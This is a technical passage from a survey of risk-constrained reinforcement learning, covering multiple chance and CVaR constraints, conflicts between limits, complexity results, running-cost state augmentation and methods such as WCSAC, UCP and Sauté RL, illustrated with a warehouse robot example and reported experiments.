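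How much this split wastes depends on how often the failures coincide. If they are independent, the robot that uses both allowances in full has a joint failure rate of 4.94%, so almost none of the total allowance is wasted. If they always coincide, the rate is 2.5% and half the allowance goes unused. With a hundred requirements that always fail together, the split is a hundred times stricter than it needs to be. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reports overly conservative results for electricity grids when constraints are perfectly correlated or when only a few are ever violated.

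Unequal shares help in the second situation. If the robot can avoid the aisle with almost no loss of performance, the operator does better to allow 0.1% for the aisle and 4.9% for collisions. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this idea, called *risk allocation*, to Ono and Williams in 2008, and divides the permitted probability wherever doing so most improves the objective. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still builds on the same inequality.

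Adding the constraints' failure probabilities counts coinciding failures more than once, and no allocation of the risk budget among the constraints recovers the part this wastes. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016) subtracts the overlap from the sum. Where the overlap is unknown, it subtracts the smallest value the overlap could have, which for $n$ events is $\max(\sum_k p_k - (n-1),\, 0)$. For two failures with a probability of 5% each, this value is zero, so the correction has no effect. The same is usually true whenever failures are rare.

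There is an exact alternative, which is to limit the worst excess:

$$P\Big(\max_k\,(C_k - d_k) \le 0\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that taking the maximum can destroy helpful structure in the original constraints. This matters less to a learner that simulates whole runs, because it only has to check whether each run broke any limit. The units of the costs do not matter, because the probability of breaking any limit depends only on the sign of the maximum, though they would matter under a CVaR limit on the maximum.

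### Adding up separate risk limits

An operator who sets separate limits may still want to know what they imply for the total. With CVaR the answer is simple:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C_1 + C_2) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C_1) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C_2) \;\le\; d_1 + d_2.$$

To see why, take the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs as ranked by total cost. Over those runs, $C_1$ averages at most its own CVaR, which is its average over the fraction $\delta$ of runs where $C_1$ is worst. The same holds for $C_2$. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR never rises as the tail fraction grows, so limits with different tail fractions also combine. For example, limiting the CVaR of $C_1$ to $d_1$ at $\delta = 0.01$ and that of $C_2$ to $d_2$ at $\delta = 0.1$ keeps the CVaR of their sum within $d_1 + d_2$ at $\delta = 0.1$.

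Meeting the summed limit does not guarantee meeting the separate limits. A robot whose collision cost is 200 and whose other costs are zero meets a summed limit of 200 but breaks a separate limit of 100 on collisions. Because costs are never negative, the summed limit guarantees only that no single cost has a CVaR above 200.

VaR limits do not add up in this way, as the two independent hazards in the first section showed. Similarly, two independent costs of 100, each with probability 4%, have a VaR of 0 each at δ = 0.05 but a VaR of 100 together. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* notes that VaR is subadditive for Gaussian losses, but the costs of rare accidents are far from Gaussian. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives a counterexample with independent, continuous losses, so the problem is not limited to costs that take only a few values.

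The problem gets worse as the number of hazards grows. If twenty independent hazards each have a 4% chance of causing an accident in a run, each one satisfies a VaR limit of 0 at δ = 0.05, yet 56% of runs contain at least one accident. A designer who divides one cost signal into several finer ones can therefore weaken the protection without changing the limits. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* mentions that a VaR rule in finance might similarly encourage a large firm to split into two smaller ones.

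The entropic measure is also not additive. At η = 0.01, Policy B from the first section (a cost of 200 in 5% of runs) has a value of 27.7. If two such hazards always occur in the same runs, their combined cost has a value of 130, more than double the 55.4 obtained by adding their separate values.

### When the limits conflict

Each of several limits may be achievable on its own even when no policy can meet them all. Suppose the robot's short route uses 60 units of charge and one step in the staff aisle, while the long route uses 100 units and avoids the aisle. Both deliver the same parcels. With average limits of 80 units and half a step, the robot can exactly meet both limits by taking each route half the time. If the operator lowers the charge limit to 70, the robot has to take the short route at least 75% of the time to meet that limit, but at most 50% of the time to meet the aisle limit.

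An algorithm may not be able to detect that the constraints conflict. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* returns "unresolved" when no policy passes its safety test. That is better than returning an unsafe policy, but it does not prove a conflict, because the test rounds costs up and can reject an acceptable policy whose total cost often ends just below the limit.

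Some learning guarantees tolerate small violations. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the learned policy may break each limit by at most a chosen ε, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of constraints. An earlier bound grew only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, but with the square of the number of states. The tolerance allows for learning errors and is too small to resolve a real conflict between constraints.

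*Slack* variables can settle one. The designer lets each limit move by some amount $\xi_k \ge 0$ and charges the agent for it:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\xi \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - h(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_k(C_k) \le d_k + \xi_k.$$

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro) uses such a relaxation cost to search for the policy and the limits together when suitable limits are not known before training. For the robot, let $h(\xi) = (\xi_1/10)^2 + (\xi_2/0.25)^2$, so that 10 extra units of charge are as bad as an extra quarter-step in the aisle. The best compromise is then to take the short route 62.5% of the time, which exceeds the charge limit by 5 units and the aisle limit by an eighth of a step. However, $h$ sets an exchange rate between charge and trespassing, which separate limits were partly meant to avoid.

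A *priority order* avoids the exchange rate. If the aisle limit comes first, the robot takes the short route half the time and overshoots the charge limit by 10 units. If the charge limit comes first, it takes the short route 75% of the time and overshoots the aisle limit by a quarter-step. Researchers call such orders *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then by their second. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety ahead of reward in this way when learning from recorded data.

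*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the known result that no single numerical score can represent a lexicographic order over a continuous range of outcomes. Each value of the first objective would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the values of the second, and the line cannot contain uncountably many separate intervals. With a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on the first objective does reproduce the order, but the designer has to know how large the weight must be.

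Strict priorities are restrictive when they apply to the costs themselves rather than to limits on them. A robot that minimises time in the aisle before considering anything else always takes the long route, even if that drains the battery. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the order with tolerances. At each level, it keeps the policies within $\epsilon_i$ of the best achievable value, then optimises the next objective among those. With a tolerance of half a step, the robot again takes each route half the time.

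Qiu and colleagues set the tolerances to zero by default and apply the priority order at each training update. The algorithm looks for the policy change that most improves the lowest-priority objective without, to a first approximation, harming the ones above it. If none exists, it drops the lowest priority and tries again. They tested this on a simulated map where an agent had to stay in bounds, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The rival methods earned more reward at the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, while theirs completed all three tasks. With two goals, swapping the priorities also swapped which goal gave the higher return. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the rivals' failures to thresholds and multipliers that are hard to set, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

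### How hard it is to satisfy several risk limits

When all the constraints are on expected costs, each extra one takes little computation, since it adds one line to the linear program for a CMDP. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) works out what changes with risk measures. It studies how to decide whether any policy for a given MDP satisfies a list of limits on expectation, VaR and CVaR.

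Both kinds of payoff here are gains, so low values are bad and every limit is a minimum. *Weighted reachability* is the value of the first target state a run reaches, or zero if it reaches none. *Mean payoff* is the average reward per step over an endless run. A policy can have several payoffs at once, each with its own limits.

Their simplest example is a single choice between two actions. Action $a$ always earns 5, while action $b$ earns 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. The constraints require an expectation of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at δ = 0.05. Always choosing $a$ violates the expectation constraint. Always choosing $b$ gives an expectation of 9 but violates the CVaR constraint, because its CVaR is 0. Choosing $a$ with probability 75% and $b$ otherwise satisfies both, with an expectation of exactly 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. No deterministic policy can satisfy both, even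 with memory, because the only choice comes at the first step, before there is any history to use.

For a single payoff, an algorithm can answer such questions in polynomial time. In the reachability case, a run can take only finitely many values, so the algorithm tries each one as the VaR. Once the VaR is fixed, all the limits are linear in the probabilities of reaching the targets, so the remaining problem can be solved as a linear program.

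With several payoffs and CVaR limits, the problem becomes NP-hard because randomising between actions can worsen CVaR. At δ = 0.2, actions $a$ and $b$ both have a CVaR of 5, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a worse CVaR of 3.75, so a CVaR limit of 5 forces the agent to commit to one action. (Křetínský and Meggendorfer write the mixture as $\lambda X_1 + (1-\lambda) X_2$, which is misleading because that expression normally means receiving a share of both payoffs in every run, and then the CVaR is at least as good as the average of the two CVaRs.)

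They use this to encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical clauses. Each variable becomes a state with one action for "true" and one for "false", and a CVaR limit forces a definite choice between them. Each clause becomes a further payoff that is positive only if the choices satisfy the clause. A policy that meets all the limits exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

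This construction needs one payoff for every variable and every clause. For reachability with a fixed number of payoffs, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, so the NP-hardness result matters less to an operator with only three concerns. The hardness also applies to the undiscounted total costs used in earlier sections, because a cost that arrives only at the end of an episode is a case of weighted reachability.

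| Payoffs | Limits | Complexity | Policies that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, either kind | One | Polynomial time | Deterministic, no memory |
| One, either kind | Two or more | Polynomial time | Randomised, two memory states |
| Several, reachability | Including CVaR | NP-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of payoffs | Randomised, two memory states |
| Several, mean payoff | CVaR, with or without expectation | NP-hard; solvable in polynomial space | Randomised, infinite memory |
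| Several, mean payoff | CVaR, VaR and expectation | NP-hard; solvable in exponential space | Randomised, infinite memory |

Křetínský and Meggendorfer knew of only an exponential-time algorithm for handling VaR limits alone on several mean payoffs, and they knew of no proof that the problem is NP-hard. Checking a process with no choices left is easy even with many payoffs, because each limit can be checked separately.

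The agent may need memory when it faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose it can take $a$ any number of times, but $b$ leads away permanently. If it chooses $b$ with any fixed positive probability at each step, nearly every run eventually takes the gamble, and the CVaR falls to 0. To keep the three-to-one mixture, the agent has to randomise once and remember the result, which requires two memory states. If its actions may be random but its memory may not, it may have to count steps instead, which requires exponentially many memory states in one three-state example. For reachability, the agent needs no memory if all target values are non-negative.

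### Dominance as a continuum of constraints

Stochastic dominance over a reference policy, which the previous section introduced as an alternative to choosing one risk measure, amounts to infinitely many limits at once. Its *first-order* form requires

$$P(C_\pi > z) \le P(C_{\mathrm{ref}} > z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

which is one chance constraint for every possible cost level, and is equivalent to the earlier condition on quantiles. *Second-order* dominance is weaker and compares the CVaRs at every tail fraction. It would be enough to control every spectral risk measure, since these are all averages of CVaRs.

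*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses the first-order version to train language models. A reward model scores how helpful a response is and a cost model scores how harmful it is, and the reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Since nobody can enforce infinitely many constraints directly, the method replaces them with one number, the total improvement across quantiles:

$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(F_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}(u) - F_{\pi}^{-1}(u)\big)^+\,du \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

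The weights $w$ can be uniform or emphasise the upper tail. Quantiles where the new policy is worse than the reference count as zero, so this is not yet dominance. Suppose that the reference always costs 50, while the policy costs 0 in 90% of runs and 1000 in the other 10%. With uniform weights $G_w$ is 45, which easily passes a requirement of 10, but the policy's average cost is twice the reference's. If $L_w$ is the corresponding total over the quantiles that got worse, then

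$$\rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\pi) = G_w - L_w,$$

so the constraint guarantees an improvement of κ only if $L_w$ is zero. The paper acknowledges this condition and expects $L_w$ to shrink towards zero during training. Its results, however, report only the difference $G_w - L_w$, which could hide a remaining loss at some quantiles.

To train with this constraint, the method samples responses, scores their costs and computes the quantiles. It then expresses $G_w$ as an *optimal transport* problem, the problem of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A smoothing term makes the result differentiable, so the learner can estimate how a change in the policy would affect it. A single multiplier controls how strongly training enforces the constraint.

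The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails dataset of human preferences. The baseline, Safe RLHF, limits the average cost. The dominance method's required improvement over the reference was 10. The reference's average cost was close to 0, so the baseline's limit was −10 (these learned scores can be negative). The cost model scored safety on BeaverTails prompts. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two responses, though some comparisons were ties.

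| Training method | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Dominance, uniform weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Dominance, VaR weights | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights (δ = 0.1) | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Dominance, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
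| Dominance, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| Dominance, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

The uniform and VaR versions had lower average shares of safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper describes its models as consistently safer than the baselines. Uniform weights are the plain form of the dominance constraint, so the emphasis on the tail seems to be what helps. The CVaR version had lower tail risk than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its responses won less often on helpfulness. The power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and did better on HarmBench. The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence for the dominance constraint itself, because each method had only three training runs and the baseline used a different learning algorithm.

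## Why a risk constraint needs a record of past cost

Suppose the warehouse robot must keep its total cost at or below 10 in every run. A pallet may block the first leg, which adds a cost of 0 or 8 with equal probability. The robot then reaches a junction with two routes. The safe route always adds a cost of 2 and leaves time for one delivery. The fast route leaves time for three deliveries and adds a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 10 in the other 10%.

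After a first cost of 0, the fast route is acceptable because the total cannot exceed 10. After a first cost of 8, the fast route could bring the total to 18, so the robot must take the safe route, for a total of 10. In both cases, the robot is at the same junction with the same load and charge, so a policy that depends only on the current state must treat them alike. If this policy ever takes the fast route, some runs will cost 18. It can meet the limit only by always taking the safe route, which cuts the average number of deliveries from two to one.

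| Route after 0 | Route after 8 | Deliveries | Mean cost | Runs above 10 | CVaR, δ = 0.1 | CVaR, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 6 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 3 | 5 | 5% | 14 | 9.2 |
| Fast | Safe | 2 | 5.5 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Safe | Fast | 2 | 5.5 | 5% | 13 | 9 |

A limit on mean cost does not create this problem. Past cost adds the same amount to the mean total cost of either route, so the fast route, with a mean cost of 1, has a lower mean total than the safe one whatever happened before.

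Under a single hard limit, ignoring past cost can reduce reward but doesn't rule out safety. A policy that always picks the action with the lowest worst-case remaining cost needs no memory, and it meets the limit if any policy does. With two hard limits, ignoring past cost can make safety impossible. Suppose a robot has a damage budget and an energy budget of 10 units each, and the first leg of its trip uses 8 units of one or the other, with equal probability. For the second leg, route A adds 5 units of damage and route B adds 5 units of energy. If the robot knows which budget is nearly used up, it can take the route that draws on the other budget and stay within both limits. Without that knowledge, it breaks a limit in half of its runs, however it chooses or randomises. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State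 Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that policies without memory can be suboptimal or infeasible under a worst-case limit.

The remedy is an *augmented state*, which combines the environment's state with a record of the past. For a limit on total cost, the record is the cost incurred so far. (Requirements about the order of events need a different record, the state of a finite automaton.)

### Turning a tail limit into an expectation

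CVaR limits need the same record, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows why. It gives CVaR as the minimum over thresholds $\nu$ of

$$f(\nu) = \nu + \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big].$$

Raising $\nu$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ increases the first term by $\epsilon$ and reduces the overshoot by $\epsilon$ in every run whose cost exceeds $\nu$, so the slope of $f$ is $1 - P(C>\nu)/\delta$. The function decreases while the fraction of runs with cost above $\nu$ is greater than $\delta$, and stops decreasing once that fraction is $\delta$ or less. The minimum is therefore at $\nu = \mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C)$, and substituting this value into $f$ gives the definition of CVaR from the first section.

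The policy that always takes the safe route is easy to check because its cost is either 2 or 10, with equal probability. For $\nu$ between these values, $f(\nu) = \nu + 0.5\,(10-\nu)/\delta$. At δ = 0.8, $f$ increases with $\nu$, so its minimum is 7, at $\nu = 2$. Averaging the worst 80% of runs directly gives the same result. This group is made up of the 50% of runs with a cost of 10 and another 30% with a cost of 2, so its average is 5.6/0.8 = 7. At δ = 0.1, $f$ decreases until $\nu = 10$, so the CVaR is 10.

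Since CVaR is a minimum, any single threshold gives an upper bound on it. A policy therefore satisfies $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le d$ exactly when some threshold satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] \le \delta\,(d-\nu).$$

The left side is an ordinary expectation, but it depends on the total cost and not on separate steps. A running total fixes that. Let $x_t$ be the cost incurred before step $t$, and charge the agent

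$$\tilde c_t = (x_t + c_t - \nu)^+ - (x_t - \nu)^+,$$

which is the part of the step's cost that lies beyond the threshold. For $\nu \ge 0$ these charges add up to exactly $(C-\nu)^+$ over a run. For a fixed $\nu$, the CVaR limit has thus become a limit on an expected total cost, as in an ordinary CMDP, except that the state is now $(s_t, x_t)$. With discounting, the agent also needs to rescale the running total at each step, as in Wachi and colleagues' budget update.

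At δ = 0.5, the best policy in the table takes the safe route after a first cost of 0 and the fast route after 8, the reverse of what the hard limit requires. One optimal threshold is 8. After a first cost of 0, the safe route never exceeds this threshold, while the fast route exceeds it by 0.2 on average. After a first cost of 8, the safe route exceeds it by 2 and the fast route by only 1 on average. No policy without memory achieves a CVaR below 9.2, so the robot can meet a limit of 9.1 only if it keeps a running total of its costs.

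*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier result that a policy can minimise CVaR if the only history it remembers is the running cost. Computing this policy is still harder than solving a CMDP, because the total cost is continuous and the algorithm has to find the threshold as well as the policy. If the total can take only finitely many values, the problem for each fixed threshold is a linear program, but the combined search over thresholds and policies is not convex. The paper describes an earlier method that solves a sequence of linear approximations and is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

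### The price of several totals

With $K$ such costs, the augmented state is $(s, x_1, \dots, x_K)$, and each CVaR limit adds a threshold. Each cost needs at most one total, so two CVaR limits on collisions can share one even if their tail fractions differ. A cost with a limit only on its mean needs no total, and a limit on the sum of several costs needs one. A joint limit generally needs all $K$ totals, because the right action can depend on which of them are close to their budgets.

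If an algorithm divides each total into 31 levels, tracking three costs multiplies the number of states by 31³, or 29,791. A neural network can take the totals as three extra inputs instead, but it has to generalise to many combinations absent from training. That may work well where the best action changes smoothly with the totals, but less well near a hard limit, where one more unit of cost can change the best action.

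### Risk over an episode and risk at each state

Many learning algorithms have a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward or cost from the current state and action. Applying the risk measure to this prediction at every state avoids keeping a running total, but the result can be wrong in either direction, as the junction shows. At δ = 0.1, the policy that always takes the fast route has a CVaR of 14 over the whole run.

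One approach is to nest the risks, calculating the risk at each step from the risk at the next. The fast route alone has a CVaR of 10, because the worst tenth of outcomes all cost 10. Adding the first leg gives 10 or 18 with equal probability, and the CVaR of that is the worst case, 18. Chow, Tamar and colleagues explain why nesting is so conservative. The CVaR of a run equals its highest possible mean cost when an opponent may make any sequence of events up to $1/\delta$ times as likely. At δ = 0.1, the opponent can use the whole factor of ten to make the fast route always fail, which leaves the first leg costing 0 or 8 with equal probability and gives a mean of 14. Under nested risk, the opponent gets a new factor of ten at each step, so it can also make the first cost of 8 certain, which raises the mean to 18.

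The *worst-case soft actor-critic* (WCSAC) of Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, applies CVaR to the discounted cost still to come, without nesting. Under their definition, a policy is safe if

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta\Big(\sum_{i \ge 0}\gamma^i c_{t+i} \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\Big) \le d \quad \text{for every } t.$$

At $t = 0$ this covers the whole run, so with a limit of 12 the policy that always takes the fast route would violate the constraint. The algorithm enforces a weaker condition. It draws past steps from a stored sample, averages their estimated risks, and raises its *multiplier*, the weight of the penalty for breaking the constraint, only if the average exceeds $d$. Suppose the sample contains the start and the junction equally often. Their risks are 14 and 10, which average 12, so the multiplier does not change even though the risk of the whole episode, 14, is above the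 limit. States late in a run lower the average because less cost remains and the critic does not count the cost the robot has already incurred.

Using only the first step of each run would remove this averaging problem, but the definition could still understate the risk when the first action is random. As the previous section showed, a random choice between two actions can have a worse CVaR than either action alone, so limiting each action's risk separately does not limit the risk of the mixture.

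The original WCSAC also assumes that future cost is normally distributed, so its critic predicts a mean and a variance and computes CVaR from them. For Policy B from the first section, which costs 200 in 5% of runs, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 100 at δ = 0.05, half the true value. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the normal approximation may underestimate cost and adds a more conservative version that predicts quantiles. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that WCSAC also sets its multiplier from the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail early in training leaves the penalty too low.

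Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured episode risk directly. They ran each trained policy for 100 complete episodes on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and averaged the ten highest total costs. Across three navigation tasks, algorithms with a limit of 25 on mean cost had tail averages between 110 and 455. Despite the paper's title, only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task kept its mean below 25. Most of these results therefore show that training failed to meet the mean limit, and provide little evidence about policies that do meet it. The one combination that met the limit had a mean of 19 and a tail average of 139.

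They then tried stricter methods on the navigation task PointGoal1, including a critic that estimated CVaR at each state and a version that added the remaining budget to the state. None met the tail limit. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail average stayed above about 130. On tasks where simulated animals and robots had to run below a speed limit, WCSAC met the tail limit for two of the four bodies. A method with a CVaR critic met it in every training run for three of the four. But on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the mean in that critic, the method still met the limit in every run, so CVaR does not seem to explain the success there. All of these experiments used a single cost signal.

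### Utility-constrained policies

Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine the running total with the constraint from Section 2, $\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+] \le 0$, which limits the expected excess over a budget $b$. Their method, *utility-constrained policies* (UCP), starts each episode with a record of $-b$ and adds every cost to it. The size of the record is the remaining budget when the record is negative and the amount over budget when it is positive.

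The critics predict 100 quantiles of the future reward and of the future cost, given the state, the record and an action. To estimate an action's expected excess at the end of the run, the agent adds the record to each cost quantile, replaces negative results with zero, and averages. At the junction after a first cost of 8, the record is −2. The fast route then brings the record to −2 with probability 0.9 and to 8 with probability 0.1, so its expected excess is 0.8. The safe route brings it to exactly 0, so it has no expected excess. After a first cost of 0, neither route has any. The agent learns to maximise predicted reward minus the multiplier times the expected excess, so it can choose different routes at the same junction depending on the record.

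UCP adjusts its multiplier using the costs of completed episodes instead of relying on the critic, as WCSAC does. Its record adds up past costs without discounting them, but its critics still discount future costs. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Moghimi and Ávila Pires use for navigation, a cost 500 steps ahead counts 0.61 times as much as one already incurred, so the predicted excess can be too low early in a run. They nevertheless found that discounting the record worked much worse. A discounted record has to scale up early costs as time passes, so the agent has to learn from a wider range of values.

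During training, each episode's budget is a random number between 0 and 30, and the multiplier takes a separate value for each of 31 budget levels. The operator can therefore choose the budget after training. On CarGoal1, the driving task from Section 2, the same set of trained policies produced these averages:

| Budget | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 6.4 |
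| 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 |

Raising the budget from 5 to 25 increased the mean cost fivefold but the return by only about a tenth. An operator who had to fix the budget before training might never have learned how little the larger one added to the return.

Requiring zero expected excess imposes an almost-sure limit. It also prevents the multiplier from falling after a good episode, though the multiplier can still rise after a bad one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, which lets the multiplier fall again. On CarGoal1 with a budget of 0, a tolerance of zero gave a return of 13.3 and a mean cost of 0.8, the default of one millionth gave 26.2 and 1.5, and one ten-thousandth gave 28.4 and 1.8.

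The trained policies do not come close to meeting that tolerance. With a budget of 25, the overruns reported in Section 2 (9.4% of episodes, by 6.4 on average) give an expected excess of about 0.6. The constraint therefore strongly penalizes overspending but gives no guarantee against it. It still controls the tail much better than a limit on the mean does. With 25 as the threshold in the CVaR formula, UCP's CVaR at δ = 0.1 is at most 25 + 0.6/0.1 = 31. The variant with a limit on the mean has a CVaR of at least 46, because its cost averages 46 over the 36.4% of episodes that exceed the budget, and the worst 10% must average at least as much.

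Without the new constraint, keeping a running total did not reduce overruns. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained two further variants for the single budget of 25, both with a limit on the mean. The one without a running total went over the budget in 29.2% of episodes, and the one with a running total in 32.6%. An agent with both a running total and a limit on the excess went over in only 0.7%. As the junction example suggests, a record of past cost is of little use to an agent whose constraint gives it no reason to react to it.

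These results also bear on Tetteh and Fleming's failures on PointGoal1, where the version of UCP trained for one budget had a mean cost of 1.9 and a return of 23.3. CVaR is never more than the mean divided by δ, as setting the threshold to zero in the CVaR formula shows, so at δ = 0.1 it is at most 19, below the limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming had found tail averages of 110 or more for policies with returns of about 25. They suggested that the hazards might lie where the robot has to go, but the UCP result shows that a policy can avoid most of the cost and still do the task well. UCP trained for three million steps, compared with at most one million in their study, which may account for part of the difference. The result also does not extend to PointButton1, where UCP with adjustable budgets exceeded 25 in 18% of episodes, at an average cost of 42.5.

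### One budget for each of three costs

With several constraints, UCP has a separate running total, cost critic and multiplier for each cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this on CarGoal2, where the usual cost combines three things: entering hazardous areas, touching vases, and setting vases in motion. They trained on all three costs separately and then varied the budgets:

| Budgets (hazards, contact, motion) | Return | Hazard cost | Contact cost | Motion cost |
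|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.24 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 | 13.72 | 2.19 | 14.25 |

Raising the budget for hazards or for moving vases mainly raised the matching cost, so the agent learned to treat the two separately. Raising the hazard budget alone improved the return by 2.7 and raising the motion budget alone improved it by 6.9, but raising both improved it by 13.6, more than the sum of the separate gains. An operator who tested one limit at a time would have underestimated the benefit of relaxing both. Vase contact was rare, and a larger budget for it left its cost almost unchanged.

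With a budget of 15 for each cost, the agent earned a return of 14.15 at a combined cost of 12.45. UCP with one budget of 25 for the combined cost earned a return of 12.5 at a combined cost of 17.2. The comparison somewhat favours the three-cost version, since its budgets add up to 45 and Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried thirteen combinations. The advantage was smaller on two other tasks. In CarButton2 the return rose from 4.7 to 5.64 at a slightly higher cost, and in CarPush2 the return was about the same (5.16 versus 5.3) at a lower cost (9.4 versus 12.4).

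The table is weaker evidence about risk than about average trade-offs. With budgets of zero, any cost is over budget, and the agent still had an average hazard cost of 2.66. For the other rows, the published results give mean costs but not how often runs exceeded each budget, or at least one of them. The critics predict the distribution of each cost separately, which is enough for separate limits. A joint limit, or a CVaR limit on the sum, would also require knowing how often the costs occur together. Training also covered the starting budgets sparsely, since three million steps make about 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, far fewer than the 29,791 possible combinations.

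Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theory as a key limitation. They have no guarantee that the combined method finds an optimal policy, and no principled explanation of why undiscounted totals work better. They also expect that more accurate learned predictions would make the agent meet its constraints more precisely.

### Penalties on the augmented state

A simpler option is to put the penalty directly into the reward. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large fixed penalty at every step after the agent has exceeded the budget. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified task, and a single policy can work with different budgets. An infinite penalty would enforce the limit almost surely, but a learner needs a finite one, which enforces the limit only approximately.

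Because the penalty is fixed, further collisions also do not make the robot's reward any worse once it has gone over budget. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's experiments, a version of Sauté RL with a budget of 5 had an average cost above 5 on all sixteen navigation tasks, so it was far from meeting an almost-sure limit.

Jiang and colleagues instead record the accumulated cost and let the penalty grow with it. In their basic version, a run that exceeds the limit $d$ loses $\lambda$ times its entire cost. The penalty therefore jumps at the limit. With $d = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a run that costs 10 loses nothing and one that costs 11 loses 11. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object to this jump because a critic has to learn it. A second version avoids the jump by penalising only the cost above the limit, so the run that costs 11 loses 1. A third gives every run over the limit the same total penalty.

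Each version corresponds to a different constraint. Jiang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the overshoot penalty is also optimal under a limit $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+] \le \beta$, where $\beta$ depends on $\lambda$. They call this a CVaR constraint, although it fixes the threshold $d$ in advance and bounds the expected overshoot. It guarantees only that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) \le d + \beta/\delta$, by the formula above. The constant charge corresponds in the same way to a chance constraint. Jiang and colleagues also extend their results to several constraints, such as a mean limit on one cost and a tail limit on another.

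These results show that a given penalty matches some limit, but an operator has a limit and must find the penalty that matches it. Jiang and colleagues start with a high value of $\lambda$ and reduce it by 5% whenever all the recent episodes have stayed within the limit. With several costs, the operator must find several penalties, and changing one can change how large the others need to be.

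## Learning with one multiplier for each constraint

With fixed penalties, an operator has to find the right price for each kind of harm by trial and error. The Lagrangian method makes this search part of training. Each constraint gets its own multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and a single objective combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k\big(\rho_k(C_k) - d_k\big),$$

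where $R$ is the total reward of a run. The aim is a policy that maximises $L$ even when the multipliers take their least favourable values for that policy. If a policy breaks a limit, a growing multiplier pushes $L$ down without bound. If it meets every limit, the lowest possible value of $L$ is the expected reward. The best policy under this rule therefore solves the constrained problem.

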